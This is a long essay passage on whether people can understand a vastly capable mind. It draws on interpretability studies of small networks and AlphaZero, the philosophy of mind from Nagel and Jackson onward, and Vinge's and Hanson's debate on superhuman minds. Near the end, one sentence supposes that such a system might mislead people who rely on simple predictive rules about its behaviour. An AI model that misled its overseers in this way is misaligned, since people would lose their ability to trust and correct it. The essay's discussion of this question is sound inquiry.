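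People can find patterns in almost anything, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse. Removing everything except the five improved performance, reducing the usual measure of error by 70 per cent. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple formulas that each used one frequency, the network's accuracy didn't change. Each removal tested a prediction, whereas Jonas and Kording had removed parts to see what happened, without a hypothesis about what each part was for.

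The description also explained why the network succeeded so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and this measure began to improve thousands of training rounds before the network's answers to new sums did. The network had been developing the circle method all along, but its answers improved abruptly only when training removed what it had memorised.

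These researchers meet almost all of the philosophers' standards for understanding how the network adds. They can explain it in their own words and predict what will break it, and a reader with a calculator can use the network's method to do another sum. But the work took a great deal of effort for one tiny network, and 79 of the 512 units fit a single frequency less well than the rest.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how other networks trained on the same task learned different numbers of frequencies and different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they could all share. That algorithm would then describe the whole family of networks, of which the five circles describe one.

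Earlier analyses of networks that had learned multiplication on the same kind of clock found every frequency in use at once, which suggested a less readable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses had used the wrong mathematical tool. The networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does.

For example, on a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their places in this list. Since 2 is second and 6 is third, the answer is the fifth number, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by their place in such a list, only a few frequencies stand out, as with addition.

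This supports Lindsay's side, because the weights of these networks had a short description all along. It also shows that failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, adds that people could decode the addition network only because they already knew the relevant mathematics and recognised it there. Humans might be unable to decode the vast system simply because nobody has yet invented the mathematics they would need.

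### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Suppose an engineer says she understands a network, and we ask her to prove that it nearly always gives the right answer. If she knows nothing about how it works, she will have to try every possible input. The more she understands, the more of this work she can skip. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding.

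Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible lists. A network gives each number in the list a share of influence over the output, and an increase of 1 in a number multiplies its influence by about 3.4. For the list 7, 41, 10, 40, the number 41 gets about 77 per cent of the influence, 40 gets nearly all the rest, and the network outputs 41.

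Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Three of them show how much the strategies vary.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works, so it tries every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths, which makes it enough to check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
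| The full account, including the way influence grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

A little knowledge of the network's structure makes the proof four million times shorter and weakens its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the full account makes the proof another 16 times shorter but the guarantee much weaker, because the account is slightly wrong. It omits small irregularities in the network's behaviour, so a proof based on it must allow for the most damage they could do. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple account more closely. A proof's length therefore reflects how much somebody understands, while the accuracy of that understanding shows in the strength of the guarantee.

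Wilkenfeld's idea that people who understand more can say more with less fits these results well. But a proof is a demanding test of understanding, because an engineer may see a network's small errors cancel out in every experiment and still be unable to prove that they must. When Gross and colleagues simplified each part of the network separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their guarantee was useless, even though the real combined error was small. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. The problem would presumably be worse in a planet-sized machine, where the chains of calculation would be vastly longer.

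The researchers also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no strikingly new insight into the networks. They had worked out how the networks pick the largest number before writing the proofs, so the method is better for evaluating an explanation than for finding one.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess better than any human, and it learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless appeared in its network during training (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

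When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in that space. To find one, they compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences from the same search. They looked for a simple direction along which the preferred positions always lie further than the worse ones, or less far if the plan is to prevent something. They kept only directions that seemed to carry information missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI program through examples.

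The grandmasters learned from examples too. They worked on a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked on new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster chose the obvious move, which takes White's bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from another square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then brings it back to the good square. The pawn move looks harmless, but it weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation this makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it provoked. This player found none of AlphaZero's four plans for that concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

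The scores appear in a preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' (2023) *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. At each stage, each player had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, 12 or 16 in all, so we can calculate the number of correct answers from the percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
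| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, although one did so by only a single puzzle. The evidence is weak because there were so few players, there was no comparison group that went without the lesson, and the puzzles afterwards were new ones that may have been easier. For one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the results "show" an improvement, but in 2025 they changed this to "suggest", which seems about right.

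The players' comments are at least as interesting as their scores, because a player who can say what a bishop move provokes understands why the move is good. The players didn't need to look at AlphaZero's weights to learn this, though they did not understand AlphaZero as a whole. Schut and colleagues had removed every concept that another program failed to learn, so nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's ideas a human could learn. Still, the study suggests a practical approach to the vast system. An engineer who studied a dozen well-chosen examples of where it puts its radiators might learn to predict the next site, and even see the reason for it, without reading any of the system's memory.

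### Large language models

The largest networks today are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text and can then write programs, answer questions and prove theorems. They are many orders of magnitude larger than the network that does clock arithmetic, and nobody expects to understand them by reading each weight. Researchers have instead looked for parts of the models' activity that correspond to things a person could recognise.

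In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a language model can put into words form something similar to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our noticing, and a small amount of information at any time enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. People can describe this information, control it and reason with it deliberately, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

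Gurnee and colleagues introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens to find these representations. A Jacobian is a table that shows how a small change in each input affects each output. *J-Space*, an outside writer's explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on a freely available model, so the technique works without access to Anthropic's own models. Its author thinks the results do not show whether Claude has experiences.

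If the findings hold up, they will help show what a system is thinking about at a given moment, a question that a list of weights leaves unanswered. They would still cover only part of what the system does. When a woman says she is planning a cake, we learn what is on her mind, but not how her brain came up with the recipe. The comparison with the brain also needs care. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes remarks from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, and notes that their model inspired much of the research. The researchers knew what they hoped to find, like somebody who looks for adders in a chip. Jonas and Kording would agree that this is a good way to start, but people who expect something else need to test the likeness.

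Park, also writing in July 2026, says there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which kinds of reasoning will emerge at a given size. Researchers have found circuits and other fragments, but they don't know what sort of mathematical object the whole network is. Park's essay reports no new research, and its purpose is to argue for more public money for mathematics, so he has a reason to emphasise the gap. His description is still fair, because nobody has given an account of a large language model that comes close to the account of the 113-hour clock.

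People can, however, come to understand what such a model produces. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture set an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper in which they checked the argument and put it into a form their colleagues could follow. Park points out that they had to discuss, simplify and improve it before other mathematicians could absorb it.

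Mathematicians can now explain why the conjecture is false, but they cannot learn how the model found the argument by checking it.

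## Does understanding a mind require imagining its thoughts?

Mathematicians understood the disproof of Erdős's conjecture without imagining what, if anything, it was like to be the model that found it. Many people would still hesitate to say that anyone understood the model, partly because they feel nobody really understands what they cannot picture. In the 1920s, physicists argued about whether they could understand the atom without being able to picture it.

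### Picturing the atom

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg found a way to calculate the light that atoms give off without saying where their electrons are. His theory, which he worked out with Max Born and Pascual Jordan, describes an electron with infinite tables of numbers, called matrices, whose entries relate to jumps between energy levels. De Regt (2001) notes in *Erwin Schrödinger* that the theory's inventors deliberately made no claims about the unobservable world inside the atom.

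MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics* quotes Erwin Schrödinger's admission in 1926 that the difficult algebra of matrix mechanics and "the lack of visualizability" had discouraged and even repelled him. His own theory, published that year, describes the electron with a wave that people can picture spreading around the nucleus. Two years later he wrote that human beings cannot really stop thinking in terms of space and time, and that they cannot understand at all what they cannot grasp in those terms.

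But Schrödinger's picture worked only for the simplest atoms. The wave for hydrogen's one electron fits into ordinary space, but the wave for helium's two electrons needs six dimensions, three for each electron, and uranium's 92 electrons need 276. Schrödinger also showed in 1926 that his theory and Heisenberg's were mathematically equivalent, so the pictures did not give him better predictions.

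According to Chemistry World's *Manipulating equations isn't the same as understanding science*, Heisenberg argued in 1930 that people invented language for daily life, which involves enormous numbers of atoms at once. He was therefore not surprised that language fails inside a single atom. In his view, mathematics does not have this limitation, and anyone who insists on a picture has to settle for incomplete analogies. He had also redefined the German word *anschaulich*, which usually means something like "picturable", to describe a theory when physicists can see what it implies for simple experiments. De Regt and Dieks's test for an intelligible theory descends from this idea. In *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories*, de Regt concludes that picturing is an important but not essential tool for making a theory intelligible.

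The discovery of electron spin, one of the cases that *Visualizability and Intelligibility* examines, shows how visualization can help physicists even when the picture is wrong. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit explained some puzzling features of the light that atoms emit by picturing the electron as a tiny spinning ball. The picture cannot be right, because the surface of such a ball would have to move faster than light. Physicists still use the concept of spin, but they no longer think of the electron as a rotating ball.

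Understanding an atom still takes more than getting the right numbers. Dellsén argues that equations need an interpretation, and a Chemistry World columnist makes the same point, admitting that a graduate student can follow the procedure mechanically, get results and hide for a while that he doesn't understand the science. A mental picture is one of several ways to get an interpretation.

### The bat

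Few people think electrons have experiences. A mind may have them, though, and a description could fit everything the mind does and still leave out what those experiences are like for it. The best-known argument for this is in Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974).

Nagel defines an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He assumes that bats are conscious, since they are mammals and people do not doubt that mice have experiences. But most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, which let them judge an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as well as people can by sight. No human sense works like this, so people have no reason to think that using sonar feels like anything a human has experienced.

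Nagel argues that a person can't imagine what it is like for a bat to be a bat, because her imagination can draw only on her own experience. If she imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, she learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. She can still form a schematic idea of the bat's experience, for instance that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional perception and that bats feel some version of hunger and fear.

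Nagel then considers whether science could fill in the rest. Scientists usually get closer to the real nature of a thing by relying less on how it appears to one kind of creature. People see lightning as a flash, but a Martian who could not see could still understand it as a physical event. Experience seems different, because the scientist wants to explain how things appear to the bat, so she moves further from her subject if she leaves out the bat's point of view.

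Nagel thinks that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true. He does not conclude that it is false, though readers often take his argument to prove more than he claims. Similarly, somebody who seals a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has good reason to think that one became the other, but may have no idea how. Nagel also allows that we might partly imagine another creature's experience. He suggests in a footnote that blind people who detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly. In his 2024 preface, he says that science needs new ideas to accommodate consciousness, and he rejects the reading that consciousness is beyond science altogether.

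The complete description of the vast system is the sort a blind Martian could use. If Nagel is right, it leaves out what the system's experiences are like for the system, supposing it has any. Our inability to conceive of those experiences would not be a reason to dismiss them. Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but we know they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing definite it is like to be a person. But Nagel's argument is about experience, so it gives an engineer who has learned about the forecast and the heat no reason to think she misunderstands why the radiators went to the pole.

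### Mary's black-and-white room

Frank Jackson's *The Qualia Problem* (1982) tries to refute physicalism. Jackson first imagines Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles that look the same to everyone else. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while Fred is blindfolded, he can take off the blindfold and sort them into the same two piles again. Fred sees two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue, where other people see only red. Scientists could learn everything about his eyes and brain without finding out what the extra colour looks like. If they then discovered how to give everybody eyes like Fred's, people would say they were finally going to find out what it looks like, which means they could not have known already.

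Jackson makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She specialises in colour vision. She knows which wavelengths affect the eye, what happens in the brain, and how all this leads a person to say "the sky is blue". Then somebody lets her out. The argument runs as follows:

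1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. On her release she learns something about it, namely what it is like to see colours.
3. So there was some information that she did not have, and not all information is physical.

Most people accept the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. The example has a real parallel in the psychologist Knut Nordby, who studied colour vision and could see no colours himself.

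The move from the second step to the third is less secure. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he has only come to know an old fact in a new way. According to the encyclopedia, most physicalists say the same about Mary. In their view, when she sees red, she comes to know in a new way a physical fact that she already knew under a scientific description.

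This may well save physicalism. But it helps less if someone claims to understand a mind completely from its description, because coming to know a fact in a new way can improve a person's understanding. John, for example, understands his situation better once he knows which city he is in.

Having an experience is not enough either. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room into one with abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but no view of the sky. Marianna now knows what it is like to see blue and red, but she still doesn't know which of these colors other people see when they look at a clear sky, and she may guess wrong. An engineer who somehow briefly had one of the vast system's experiences would be in the same position. She would need the description to find out when the system has that experience and what it does as a result.

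### What Mary gains

Daniel Dennett doubts that Mary learns anything. He thinks people who say she does are picturing somebody who knows a lot about colour, whereas Mary knows everything physical about it, and nobody can picture that. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to fool her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She notices the trick immediately because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her.

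The usual response is that even if Mary spots the trick, she now has a new way of thinking about blue, and so has learned something. Dennett's warning about intuition still holds, because few people have reliable intuitions about what somebody could work out from 10⁴⁵ bits. But the engineer can't read the bits, so she can't use them to work out what the system's experiences are like, even if a mind like Mary's could.

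David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argues that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. He compares people to a simple machine that recognises patterns by matching them against templates, and makes a template only when it is shown a pattern. Even if the machine stored a full description of a pattern it had never been shown, it would fail to recognise that pattern. It would lack an ability, or at most lack the information in a form it could use.

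In Earl Conee's counterexample, Martha is very good at visualising the shade halfway between two others. Somebody tells her that cherry red, which she has never seen, lies halfway between burgundy red and fire red, which she knows. She can now imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does. Conversely, a person who cannot visualise colours surely knows what green is like while staring at something green. Conee thinks that Mary becomes acquainted with colour, as one does with a city, and that this is neither learning a fact nor gaining an ability.

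Whether Mary gains a fact or an ability matters a great deal for physicalism but less for understanding, because on accounts such as Hills's, understanding consists largely of abilities. An earlier list of abilities by Lewis includes predicting one's own behaviour by imagining oneself in a situation, which is close to what Hills requires. So Mary may understand colour vision better after her release even if Lewis is right that she learned no new facts.

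It is hard to say how much better she understands it now, because she could already answer almost any question about it. In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who feels no compassion or piety but can predict everything people will do and say at an armistice commemoration. If prediction is all he can do, he may be missing the point of the ceremony. If he could also explain what the mourners had lost and why standing in silence seemed fitting to them, he would still lack their grief, but it's not obvious that he would lack anything else.

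Jackson later abandoned the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that purely physical causes take Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing it. He thinks people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires, so he concludes that we should not take what Mary learns to go beyond the physical.

Jackson now believes that a person could in principle deduce what red is like from enough physical information, so he had to explain why the opposite seems so obvious. He suggests that seeing red gives Mary information about complicated relations among the things going on inside her. People normally have to piece such information together. A traveller who lands in Chicago, for example, can't tell by looking whether the weather is typical for the time of year. But Mary gets the information instantly, the way people see that something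 is round, so it seems to her like information about some simple extra property.

In 1993 Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel, drawing on detailed work on how bats' brains process echoes. She argued that nobody can tell in advance how much of a bat's point of view science will leave unexplained. Moustached bats, for example, lower the pitch of their calls as they speed up, so that the echoes come back near 61 kilohertz, where their hearing is sharpest. Facts like this show which differences in the world a bat can detect and which mean nothing to it. We can learn a good deal from them about what the world contains for a bat, even if we can't learn what sonar feels like.

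### Describing experience to outsiders

Nagel had hoped for something similar. At the end of the 1974 paper he proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that even creatures who cannot have them could understand. He suggests starting by looking for concepts that would explain seeing to a person blind from birth. Comparing red to the sound of a trumpet wouldn't help her, as anyone who has experienced both knows. The structure of perception might be easier to convey, though he expects that the description would always leave something out.

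People judge orange to be more like red than like green, and from enough such judgments psychologists can map the structure of colour as a circle. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found that people with red-green colour blindness produced something close to the usual circle when they judged the colours by name alone, though not when they looked at the colours themselves, so they had learned the structure of experiences they could not have. The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee has since argued that structure is the part of experience that an objective phenomenology can capture, because a person can understand the structure without having had the experience.

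Nagel also counts some zoology as progress. In 1973 and 1974 he talked at length with Donald Griffin, who had discovered echolocation in bats and later campaigned for research into animal consciousness. When Ristau described how much Griffin and others had found out about the experiences of bats, Nagel replied that she had wrongly presented him as believing that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat, and that her results were exactly the kind of thing he had in mind.

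An engineer could try this on the vast system. She might find out which of its states it treats as similar, which it can tell apart and which lead it to change its plans. If the system has experiences, her map would describe some of their structure. It might not settle everything, since a perfectly symmetrical circle of colours would look the same if each colour changed places with its opposite. (The human colour circle is lopsided, which rules out most such swaps.)

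### Thinking the same thoughts

Choosing the pole was a decision, unlike perceiving by sonar or seeing the redness of a tomato, which are sensations. People usually understand one another's decisions by working through the reasons for them.

In the 1890s the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted nature, which people explain, with mental life, which they understand. He later described this understanding as a kind of reliving, in which someone uses another person's words and actions to go through that person's experience. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood made the idea more precise in *The Idea of History* (1946). He argued that a historian who wants to understand a Roman emperor's edict has to re-enact the emperor's thought by seeing the situation as he saw it, considering the alternatives and working out for herself why he chose as he did.

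Collingwood thought a historian could re-enact the emperor's thoughts but not his headache. In his view, sensations belong to the moment when someone has them, but a thought can occur again in another person's mind. A student who works out why the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal thinks what Euclid thought, whatever it was like for Euclid to think it. Nagel makes a related suggestion in his footnotes, that people imagine a mental state "sympathetically" by putting themselves into a state resembling it. For Collingwood, the resemblance has to be in the content and the reasons, so a historian can succeed even if her thoughts feel nothing like the emperor's.

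The British philosopher Jane Heal has argued that people often have no way to predict someone's thoughts except by thinking about the same subject themselves. A woman who wants to know what a friend will conclude about a problem can start from the friend's beliefs, think the problem through and see where she ends up. To make the same prediction from a theory of how people think, she would have to use the theory to work out which of the friend's thousands of beliefs are relevant to the problem, and nobody has a theory that makes this possible in general. Heal's method only works for thinking that makes sense, so the woman couldn't use it to predict what her friend will do when drunk.

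Stephen Grimm thinks understanding what people do also requires seeing how their goals could seem worth pursuing. A man who walks ten miles every day to touch a particular lamp-post may plan his route sensibly, and others can follow every part of the plan, but they won't feel they understand him until they learn why the lamp-post could matter to somebody.

Anyone can re-enact the choice of the pole in a few seconds by reasoning from the forecast to the new radiators. But this reconstruction would be just as easy if it were wrong. The system may have compared a million sites on four hundred measures, and heat may have hardly affected the choice. Historians can check their reconstructions against documents, and the engineer can test hers by using it to predict where the system will build if the forecast changes.

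She would have more trouble understanding the system if it had an aim that meant nothing to her. Suppose it always gives each region a prime number of radiators and values this for its own sake. She could discover the rule and use it to predict every new site correctly and explain each choice. By Grimm's standard, she still would not understand the system in the way she understands a neighbour who wants a cooler house.

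### Feeling, subject and reasoning

"Nobody can imagine its thoughts" can mean that nobody can imagine how the thoughts feel, what they are about, or how the reasoning works. A person may be unable to imagine one of these but easily imagine the others.

How a thought feels is often the least important part of understanding it. A red-green colorblind driver still understands the thought that the light is red, and stops. When the vast system adds 7 and 5, this may be unlike anything in human experience, but a child knows what the sum is about and how to do it.

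People can be unable to understand what a thought is about because they lack a concept. Before Georg Cantor developed his theory of infinite sets in the nineteenth century, nobody could think about transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of those sets. Nagel remarks that the numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor found them. The obstacle was temporary because Cantor could teach the idea to other mathematicians, although he could not have told them what it had been like to discover it. Nagel thinks other concepts may be permanently beyond human understanding.

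A vast system's reasoning can be impossible for a person to follow simply because it is long. Suppose the system proves a theorem in 10¹² steps. At a billion steps a second, one processor could do it in under 17 minutes. A person who checked one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years. Yet the theorem might be a one-line statement about whole numbers, and each step might be as simple as replacing *x* + 0 with *x*. A person could then understand the theorem and imagine thinking any single step, but couldn't think through all of them in a lifetime.

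If 32,000 people shared the work, they could finish in a year. They would then have an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but none of them would have seen more than a tiny fraction of the proof.

How much of the proof one person could understand depends on how it divides up. Suppose the theorem follows from a thousand simpler claims, each of those follows from a thousand simpler ones, and so on for four levels, with 10¹² steps at the bottom. At one claim per second, a person could read the top thousand in 17 minutes. She could then choose one that puzzled her and follow it down to the simplest steps, all in a little over an hour. She would never see the entire proof, but she could find out why any particular part of it was true. Mathematicians already work somewhat like this when they rely on other people's theorems and look up the details they doubt.

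A proof might not divide into a thousand claims that she could read first, because every step might depend on others scattered throughout the trillion. She could then check steps for the rest of her life and have no better idea why the theorem was true.

### If the system has no experience

A machine with no experiences could produce the long proof, and human readers would struggle with it just as much, so the difficulty has nothing to do with consciousness.

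If the vast system thinks but has no experiences, its thoughts don't feel like anything, so Nagel's and Jackson's arguments give no reason to say that the description leaves something out. A person who knew what the system's thoughts were about and could follow its reasons would understand its thinking as fully as anyone could, although some of the concepts might be too strange, or the reasoning too long, for her to get that far.

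Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such a machine could have experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects experience with being a living thing that keeps itself going, and Jaan Aru and colleagues doubt that consciousness can be separated from the organised complexity of living systems. On either view, a ball of diamond is a poor candidate for consciousness. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober, whose work Nautilus describes, start from the principle that the Earth is unlikely to be special, so it would be strange if the only conscious beings in the universe were the flesh-and-blood creatures living here. This principle supports consciousness in aliens made of other materials more directly than it supports consciousness in any particular computer. David Chalmers defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", conscious beings that have never been able to sense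 anything.

In the second essay of his 2024 book, Nagel guesses that an experience and its corresponding brain state are two aspects of one thing, for which nobody yet has a concept. Thirst, for instance, would be physical from the outside and a feeling from the inside, and neither could occur without the other. A theory that supplied the missing concept might let people work out from a machine's description whether it had experiences. Nagel calls the idea "pure speculation".

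Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, thinks much of this debate rests on a mistake. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he follows the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use in a shared language. On this view, words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what is public, including bodies, brains and behaviour. Shanahan's example is the octopus. Divers spent years among octopuses, scientists studied their nerves and behaviour, and in 2022 the British Parliament recognised them in law as sentient, all without anyone having to experience an octopus's mind from the inside.

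For stranger cases, Shanahan asks whether people could "engineer an encounter" by putting themselves in a position to interact with a thing in light of a purpose they can discern in it. He imagines a featureless white cube that astronauts bring back from the Moon. It does nothing except give off a distinctive pattern of heat. Scientists discover that the cube is running a computation. After much study, they identify one process that simulates a world of objects and another that controls a single object in that world, as a creature controls its body. Engineers then find a way to add an object of their own to that world and steer it. They still don't know whether the creature is conscious, but they can now meet it and begin to find out, as the divers did.

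Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, considers an entity whose behavior is as complex as a whole human society's and that nobody can make sense of. He says that the concept of consciousness doesn't apply to it, and that it belongs at the bottom of a chart of possible minds, with the brick. Many people would say instead that it might be conscious in some way forever hidden from us. They would place it in a region of the chart that Shanahan leaves empty and calls the "void of inscrutability". He thinks chatbots based on language models belong at the edge of this void, because they use language much as people do but are in other ways more exotic than an octopus.

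Nagel's Martians are a problem for this view. If they could not make sense of human behaviour, they would have the same grounds for classing people with the brick, and people know that this would be wrong. Shanahan would reply that the objection relies on the idea of private inner facts, which Wittgenstein taught him to distrust. Readers who are sure that their own pain is real, whatever a Martian concludes, will probably side with Nagel. They can still accept Shanahan's practical advice, because interacting with a strange mind is a good way to learn about it even if some facts remain hidden.

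The vast system is a better candidate for an encounter than the white cube was at first. People can already tell from where it puts its radiators that one of its purposes is keeping cool, and it shares a physical world with them. They could shade one side of the planet, or send it a false forecast, and see what it did. If after many years of this they agreed about whether it was conscious, Shanahan would say they had nothing left to learn on that question, while Nagel would say they might all be mistaken.

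## Can a weaker mind understand a stronger one?

If the vast system's reasoning were beyond people, they could shade one side of it and send it false forecasts for centuries and still learn very little. Vernor Vinge expected superhuman minds to be beyond us in this way. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not know. In Kelly's interview *Singular Visionary* (1995), he called everything beyond that point "completely unknowable".

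### Mark Twain and the goldfish

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use. If someone brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, explaining the world to him would take a day or two. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected superhuman minds to leave people in the goldfish's position.

In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that only runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. He did not think speed alone would produce the second kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

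In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise these ideas. Thirteen wrote comments, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds, but these commentators objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no mind can understand another much higher up. He thought it mattered far more whether a mind can understand anything abstractly, and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish can't understand anything abstractly. They don't understand other goldfish either, so their failure to understand us is poor evidence that the distance between us is the cause.

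Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable minds, but he saw little reason to doubt that somebody could explain those concepts to us or that we could develop them ourselves. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He also argued that some very stupid computers can understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. The second example is weaker because a computer may store an explanation and calculate with it without understanding it.

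Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's mind and would make decisions on the advice of an enormous unconscious part, so it would be much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The engineer could imagine being the conscious part that approves the new radiators at the pole, but the reasons for choosing the pole would mostly lie in the unconscious part, which she couldn't imagine.

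Vinge also made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found this hard to object to and turned to how soon it would happen. But in a 2008 interview reproduced in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge brought up the goldfish again and said he was probably more convinced than most people that we cannot see past the arrival of such minds.

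### What a butterfly gets right

People who say we would be like insects to a superhuman mind usually mean we would understand nothing about it. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the email discussion, Hal Finney examines the comparison more carefully. Insects probably don't understand anything, he writes, so we learn little from their failure to understand people. But an insect's instincts do contain a model of its world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Finney therefore asks whether the insect's model predicts human behaviour in its own terms.

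Insects do quite well by this test. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal that may be dangerous, which is sometimes correct, since some people try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have flourished around humans without understanding human institutions such as mortgages. Finney concludes that people might predict simple things about a superhuman mind, at the level people can understand, while its mental life remained far beyond what they could imagine.

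People can use the insect's model against it. A cockroach's model classes poisoned bait as food, so the cockroach has no warning of the danger. Similarly, the rule "the vast system puts radiators wherever it expects heat" may be reliable as long as the system has no reason to mislead anyone who relies on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between predicting what posthumans will do and knowing what their lives are like, two things that Vinge's word "unknowable" combines. Bostrom thought people could already make some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to follow some of the rules that economists apply to rational agents. But even if people knew that posthumans would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, they wouldn't know how such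 intense pleasure feels. In that sense, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

Bostrom was right to keep these apart, but his own predictions are not very secure, since they depend on what posthumans want.

### Knowing who will win

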